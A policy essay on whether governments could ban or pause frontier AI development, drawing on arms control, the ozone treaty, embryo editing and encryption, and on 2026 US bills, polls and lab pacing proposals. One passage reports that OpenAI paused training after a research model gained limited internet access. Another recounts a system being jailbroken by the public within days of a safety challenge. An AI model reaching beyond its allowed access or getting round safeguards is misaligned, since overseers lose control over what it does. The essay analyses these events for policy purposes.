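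The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty banning such weapons. This was real restraint, though a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could give up biological weapons with little risk to its security.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member countries (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) but still no independent inspection body. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one verification proposal because it might reveal companies' proprietary information. AI labs would object to inspectors reading their code for the same reason. Even inspections don't guarantee compliance. Syria used chemical weapons while it belonged to a treaty that had inspectors, and it lost some of its membership rights as a result.

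### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has ratified it, and the world has phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). The ozone hole in 2026 was the largest in a decade because of unusual weather. But Paul Newman of the University of Maryland, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that it could have been 1–2 million square miles larger if these chemicals were still as common as at their peak in 2000 (ABC Audio, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

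The ban on CFCs is the most successful of the five, and it also required the least of governments. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and poorer countries got more time to switch. Scher puts the CFC market of the 1980s at around $10 billion. Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Narrower AI systems could do some of what AGI would do, but nobody has a substitute that investors would value as highly.

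Countries were supposed to stop making CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, by 2010, but some producers cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, and others later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. Scientists noticed the increase through atmospheric monitoring that the treaty required. The illegal production then ended, according to South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, but an unknown amount of the gas remains trapped in foam and will leak out over the years.

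It took six years to catch the producers who broke the ban on CFC-11, even though the gas spreads around the planet and shows up in air samples. A training run leaves no such trace. A delay would also matter much more for AI. A few extra years of CFC-11 emissions set back the ozone layer's recovery slightly, but a ban on AGI would fail if even one hidden project succeeded.

A legal exemption has done more lasting damage. The Montreal Protocol doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Negotiators thought only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Instead, this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of the chemicals escape. A study published in April 2026 estimates that at current rates this could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. Negotiators of an AI treaty would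 also be tempted to allow exemptions, such as for inference, medical research and small training runs. Each is reasonable now, but AI methods change much faster than industrial chemistry, so these exemptions could become harmful sooner.

### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries then outlawed human reproductive cloning, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Nobody has proved that a cloned human exists. These bans were easy to keep because cloning often produces dead or sick animals and very few people want a clone.

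Editing an embryo's genes is more useful, and the restraint has been weaker. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make children resistant to HIV. A third child followed. A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. According to a New York Times report relayed by Vesti.bg, he now lives in a government-backed research park near Beijing without a passport and is editing genes again, in mice. He says that a government-funded medical academy recently offered him a job.

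Punishment seems to have deterred others for a while, since no further births from edited embryos have come to light, but it didn't remove the demand. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a growing commercial push to edit embryos, including to make people smarter. The Financial Times, as summarised by Ifeng, reports that two American embryo-editing start-ups have closed, one for lack of money and the other after a dispute between its founders. A third, Preventive, raised nearly $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that a founder of the start-up that closed after the dispute has since started Origin Genomics, which aims to show that the technique is safe.

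The embryo-editing case offers some support for research bans. A strong professional taboo and one prison sentence held back a technique that many laboratories could attempt. But $30 million is far less than the money invested in AI, and a secretly developed AI system might soon help its developers build a better one, which a secretly edited embryo can't do.

### Encryption was too easy to copy

Until the late 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. American users could have 128-bit keys, which nobody could break that way.

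In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The US government relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000.

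US export controls on encryption had some effect. For several years, many people outside the United States used web browsers with weak encryption because American companies weren't allowed to give them anything stronger. Big companies obeyed the rules, and most users took whatever those companies supplied. But the government couldn't keep knowledge of strong encryption from anyone who actively wanted it.

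Training methods and model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, so a ban on publishing them would probably fail too. But PGP ran on any home computer, while someone who steals a frontier model needs expensive chips to run it and far more of them to train its successor. As long as AI needs special hardware, controls on chips could therefore work where controls on encryption could not.

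### The technologies nobody remembers

Five famous cases are a small and biased sample. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate restraint because technologies that were never built rarely get into history books. Edward Teller, co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon with a yield of 10 gigatons, hundreds of thousands of times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many still need proper investigation.

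Some of the rejected technologies look extremely valuable. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, would be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. But the benefits would go to the whole world, so no company could collect more than a small fraction of that value, whereas an AI lab expects to keep much of what it earns.

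Selection bias can also make restraint look more common than it was. A list of abandoned technologies includes many that were impractical, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, and it doesn't show how often governments considered stopping a technology but went ahead. Undetected cheating gets counted as restraint too. Someone assessing the biological weapons treaty in 1985 might have called it a success, even though the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

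Maas doesn't think the record makes restraint on AI likely. He observes that governments and companies found it easier to abandon a technology when development was long and uncertain, when it made no money along the way, and when a single institution was in charge. AI makes money at every stage, and many organisations are developing it.

Campaigners for a ban often point instead to things that governments already regulate strictly. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists many examples from the United States, from new drugs and housing to hairdressing. These show that governments can slow an industry down, sometimes by more than they intend, but not that they can do so everywhere at once. Drug regulation can work without worldwide agreement, because patients in a country that rejects a drug are no worse off if another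 country approves it.

### Which of these cases does AI resemble?

AI's hardware makes it most similar to nuclear weapons. A few companies make the essential parts, the largest sites are hard to hide, and most countries cannot afford to build them. These features let a few suppliers and inspectors limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They are, if anything, more pronounced for AI chips than for uranium, which many countries can mine.

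Critics often overestimate how much dual use hinders a ban. Dozens of countries have wanted nuclear power, and *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) credits deliberate policy with keeping most of those programmes from producing weapons. But governments could restrict weapons-grade uranium without blocking nuclear power, because ordinary power reactors don't need it. Useful AI models are harder to separate from dangerous ones because, as Scher says, a more powerful model is both more valuable and more dangerous.

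The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also stable. The IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms is about as meaningful today as it was in the 1970s. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls at least threefold a year by the usual estimate. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell that fast, 25 kilograms would shrink to less than half a gram in ten years, and no inspectors could keep track of it.

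AI software is like encryption, and AI is worth far more commercially than any technology in the table was when governments restricted it. Both features make a ban easier to evade and harder to keep in place for decades. Past treaties also offer little guidance on when to lift a ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined eight arms control and environmental agreements and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most proposals for AI call for restrictions that last until somebody can build it safely, so their drafters will have to invent such conditions.

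The nuclear precedent is therefore more relevant to large training runs than to small ones. A run that takes 100,000 chips is something like a uranium enrichment plant, and a determined coalition could probably prevent most countries from building one. A run that takes 16 chips is more like PGP, and would be harder to prevent. Better training methods steadily reduce the number of chips a run needs, which makes a ban harder to enforce.

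## Would governments adopt such a ban and keep it?

The United States probably won't ban frontier AI development before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. A law that lets officials delay or block particular models is much more likely. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few want to stop it altogether. The heads of the leading labs now say much the same.

### Where the politics stands in December 2026

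Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill is still in committee in both houses, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In September the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in January, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda "on day 1". But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it passes, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes.

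Trump dismissed the labs' September call for a slowdown by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. He softened a little in early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

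In practice, his administration already interferes with individual models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

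Congress has three other serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models? | What else could the government do? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Little: it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
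| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop models |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what campaigners want, because a regulator with power over "inputs" could presumably set a training cap. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If training methods improve threefold to tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 5 to 30 during those 18 months. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once.

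Even modest AI bills move slowly. None of the 11 bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by September. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the package with Lori Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow".

Other governments are more sympathetic to restrictions, but they have less control over the labs. Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Those powers could make a dangerous model less profitable, but they wouldn't stop an American company from training it.

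UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in November for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reports. The same month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

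Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, is more hopeful about a treaty in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Hunt points out that 98% of the world's countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and wants Britain to lead negotiations on superintelligence. Britain has diplomatic experience, but it can't make the United States or China agree.

### What do voters want?

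Support for restrictions depends heavily on the question. The table paraphrases three that pollsters put to Americans in September 2026.

| Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Is AI developing "too fast", "too slow" or at a pace that is "about right"? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Public First, for Politico | Should development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
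| Data for Progress | Do you support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |

The AP-NORC figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) show that people are uneasy about the pace, but not that they support a ban. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want it to slow down. In a YouGov poll the same month, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

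The Data for Progress result is the most favorable to Sanders and Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that even 63% of Republican voters supported the proposal. But the question as reported didn't mention China or any cost.

When Public First gave respondents a case for continuing as well as a case for pausing, support for a pause fell below half. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Nearly half of these voters, whom Republican members of Congress worry about most, also said the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

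A Public First poll found similar results in six countries. In Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, 45–51% favoured a pause and 31–40% favoured continuing. The poll didn't cover China.

In an AP-NORC poll that asked about each aim separately, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. A politician could therefore probably win support for strict controls, but *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI. None of these polls measured how much people would give up for a slowdown, or whether the issue would change their vote.

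### A slower pace is not a ban

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

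In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the labs must improve their models more slowly, though progress "will still seem fast". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

In November, Amodei followed with a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but wants a lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

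If a lab produces a much stronger model every six months, that wait would take up a third to a half of each interval. Its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so progress would slow by less than that fraction and would not stop.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on 30 November. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, a measure that Kaplan criticises.

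A rule that lets labs develop past a set limit only if they show adequate safeguards could become a ban without anyone voting for one. Development would stop at the limit for as long as no lab could meet the requirement. The rule's strictness would depend on who judges the safeguards. However, Altman wrote in September that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

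There are good reasons to be wary of letting the labs set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that races to build superintelligence in order to set a good example also encourages others to race.

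The labs also kept releasing stronger models after the September statements, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Their leaders may still be sincere, since a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. But a government shouldn't assume from their statements that they would accept strict legal limits.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

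OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It describes the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and says elsewhere that pausing put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects while it worked to improve security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

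So a leading lab can stop its most valuable work at short notice and survive. This is evidence that competition doesn't make every pause impossible, at least when a company has just had a bad scare.

OpenAI's pause is weak evidence about a long halt. Even if all of the company's research had stopped, it would have lost only eleven days, and its competitors were free to carry on. OpenAI also chose when to stop and resume. Nobody knows whether it would have kept its research paused for six months while Anthropic and Google moved ahead, and its own executives complain that they often make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. A law that applied to every lab would remove that uncertainty, at least within one country.

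### What would a halt cost?

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) makes one of the most careful cases for restraint despite its drawbacks. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) In some realistic scenarios, making AI safe may take more time than competing developers allow. In Carlsmith's view, someone who admits this but rejects any serious slowdown is planning to die in those scenarios. He wants governments to build the ability to stop AI development before they know whether they will need it.

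The most obvious cost is the loss of what better AI could do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so each year of delay might cost millions of lives. Carlsmith discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that weighs those deaths against the danger of building superintelligence too early. In a simple version, R is the chance that building it now ends in catastrophe. A year of safety research lowers R by d, and b is the yearly risk of dying from something that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. Waiting another year improves the odds if

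(1 − b) × (1 − R + d) > 1 − R

so d has to be larger than roughly b × (1 − R). With R at 20%, the minimum is:

| Whose survival? | Yearly background risk (b) | How much the danger must fall each year (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation, on Carlsmith's estimate | 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |
| An average person, on Carlsmith's estimate | 0.75% | 0.6 percentage points |
| An average person, on Bostrom's estimate | 2.5% | 2 percentage points |

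Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily exceed the lower figures for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom counts only people alive today and concludes that they should want a pause of a few years at most, roughly. Both treat the speed of safety research as more important than the initial risk, R. If R is only 1%, research can remove at most one percentage point of risk, so on Carlsmith's estimate an average person shouldn't want to wait more than about a year.

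A halt would also leave some companies with chips and buildings they can't use as planned. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments show how much money is at stake. However, the chips could still run existing models, and the labs would save the money they now spend developing successors. A lab might even become more profitable if its competitors couldn't release anything better. The heaviest losses would probably fall on chipmakers and on data centre owners who had borrowed expecting growth, and both would have a strong reason to lobby against the ban.

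Governments might also reject a ban for military reasons. The Washington Free Beacon argues that no sane leader would give up advanced tools for cyber defence when attacks are already common, and reports that Chinese hackers have attacked Taiwanese government websites with a type of program that can be built on open-weight models. A ban on training needn't take away defenders' existing tools. But if only one side stopped, its defences would gradually fall behind the other side's attacks, so this objection is much stronger against a ban in one country than against a joint halt.

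Racing ahead has military risks too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that rivals may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. It suggests that the United States show it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. If rivals believed this, it might reduce the danger without a halt. Carlsmith thinks campaigners for AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that a slowdown could help authoritarian governments catch up.

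The last drawback is that a halt would favour whoever already has the best models. A low training cap would keep newcomers from building rival models, though good open-weight models would limit this advantage. Governments could also regulate prices and access, as they do with other monopolies.

Carlsmith worries more about the concentration of power at the international level. A national regulator can approve models without owning any, just as an aviation authority approves aircraft without building them. No neutral body of that kind oversees both the United States and China, so an international ban might lead to one joint project, or to one country using military superiority to enforce the rules on everyone else. Splitting oversight between several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date would reduce this risk. Uncontrolled competition might also concentrate power even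 more, in a single company or government that wins.

### Who decides when it is safe to resume?

The American bill's pause lasts until the new department is fully staffed, so a president could shorten it by filling the posts quickly or prolong it by leaving some empty.

An international ban is harder to end well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich, examines possible conditions for relaxing a cap on training compute. The table gives some of his ratings.

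| Condition for relaxing the cap | Does it track the real danger? | Is it easy to check? | Does it leave states free to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Progress on safety is the condition that matters most, but nobody knows how to define it. A council of experts could decide, though governments might not accept its judgement. A technical test could give false reassurance. Finke cites one AI system that withstood about 3,000 hours of attempts to make it give harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Companies would have a strong financial interest in passing such a test even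 if their models were unsafe, while opponents of AI would have a reason to keep the ban after the danger had passed.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, and the member states would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any state that wanted to resume would have considerable power, because it could refuse an extension. If the treaty had no end date and could be lifted only by unanimous consent, the most cautious state would have that power instead.

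The organisation would also need to judge whether a new model was safe, which might require access to its developer's secrets. Carlsmith considers this one of the largest obstacles to a cooperative halt between rivals, since neither would trust the other's inspectors with those secrets. The two countries could share their methods, but the one ahead would then give up part of its lead. Or they could ban all further progress until they found a better solution, which would be simpler but harder to win support for.

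Governments that adopt a ban may still leave it early. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and it has left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and left again. Finke would let states withdraw from an AI treaty with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest large data centre took to build. But a country that already has the chips doesn't need to build anything, so inspectors would have to keep control of existing chips until the notice period ended.

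Carlsmith doubts that governments could keep up a ban for decades, because leaders change and research on training methods is hard to police. He thinks a ban lasting a few years is realistic if governments want it badly enough, and that political will could grow quickly as AI begins to affect people's lives. He seems right on both points. After the incidents of summer 2026, Congress moved from vague concern to detailed bills within months, but that concern could fade just as quickly during a quiet year.

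### Would a sudden restart be worse than no pause?

Chip stocks can keep growing and training methods can keep improving during a halt on training. If the halt lasted five years, with the stock of chips growing 2.2-fold a year and training methods improving 1.4-fold a year, developers would end it with about 280 times as much effective compute as when they stopped. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, they could make nearly two and a half years of ordinary progress in their first large training runs. Society would have little time to adapt, and researchers would have few intermediate models in which to discover problems. More companies and countries might also start level, making the new race closer than the old one.

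AGI would still arrive about two and a half years later than without the halt, and safety researchers would have had five years to study existing models. The restart would be worse than no pause only if researchers learned little in that time, or if the jump caused a disaster that gradual progress would have avoided. Both are possible. For example, work on today's models might not apply to much stronger ones.

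Governments can make the jump smaller. If they also froze the stock of chips, effective compute would grow only about fivefold in the five years, equal to about nine months of ordinary progress. They could also raise the cap in steps, as Finke suggests. If the cap rose tenfold a year, developers would need about 1.7 years to make full use of the extra chips, although they would benefit from the better methods immediately.

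Carlsmith wants limits that stay in place at every new level of capability, with a new decision each time about whether to continue, rather than a single pause followed by a free race. This would avoid the worst kind of restart, but governments would have to keep making that decision for as long as anyone wanted to build stronger AI.
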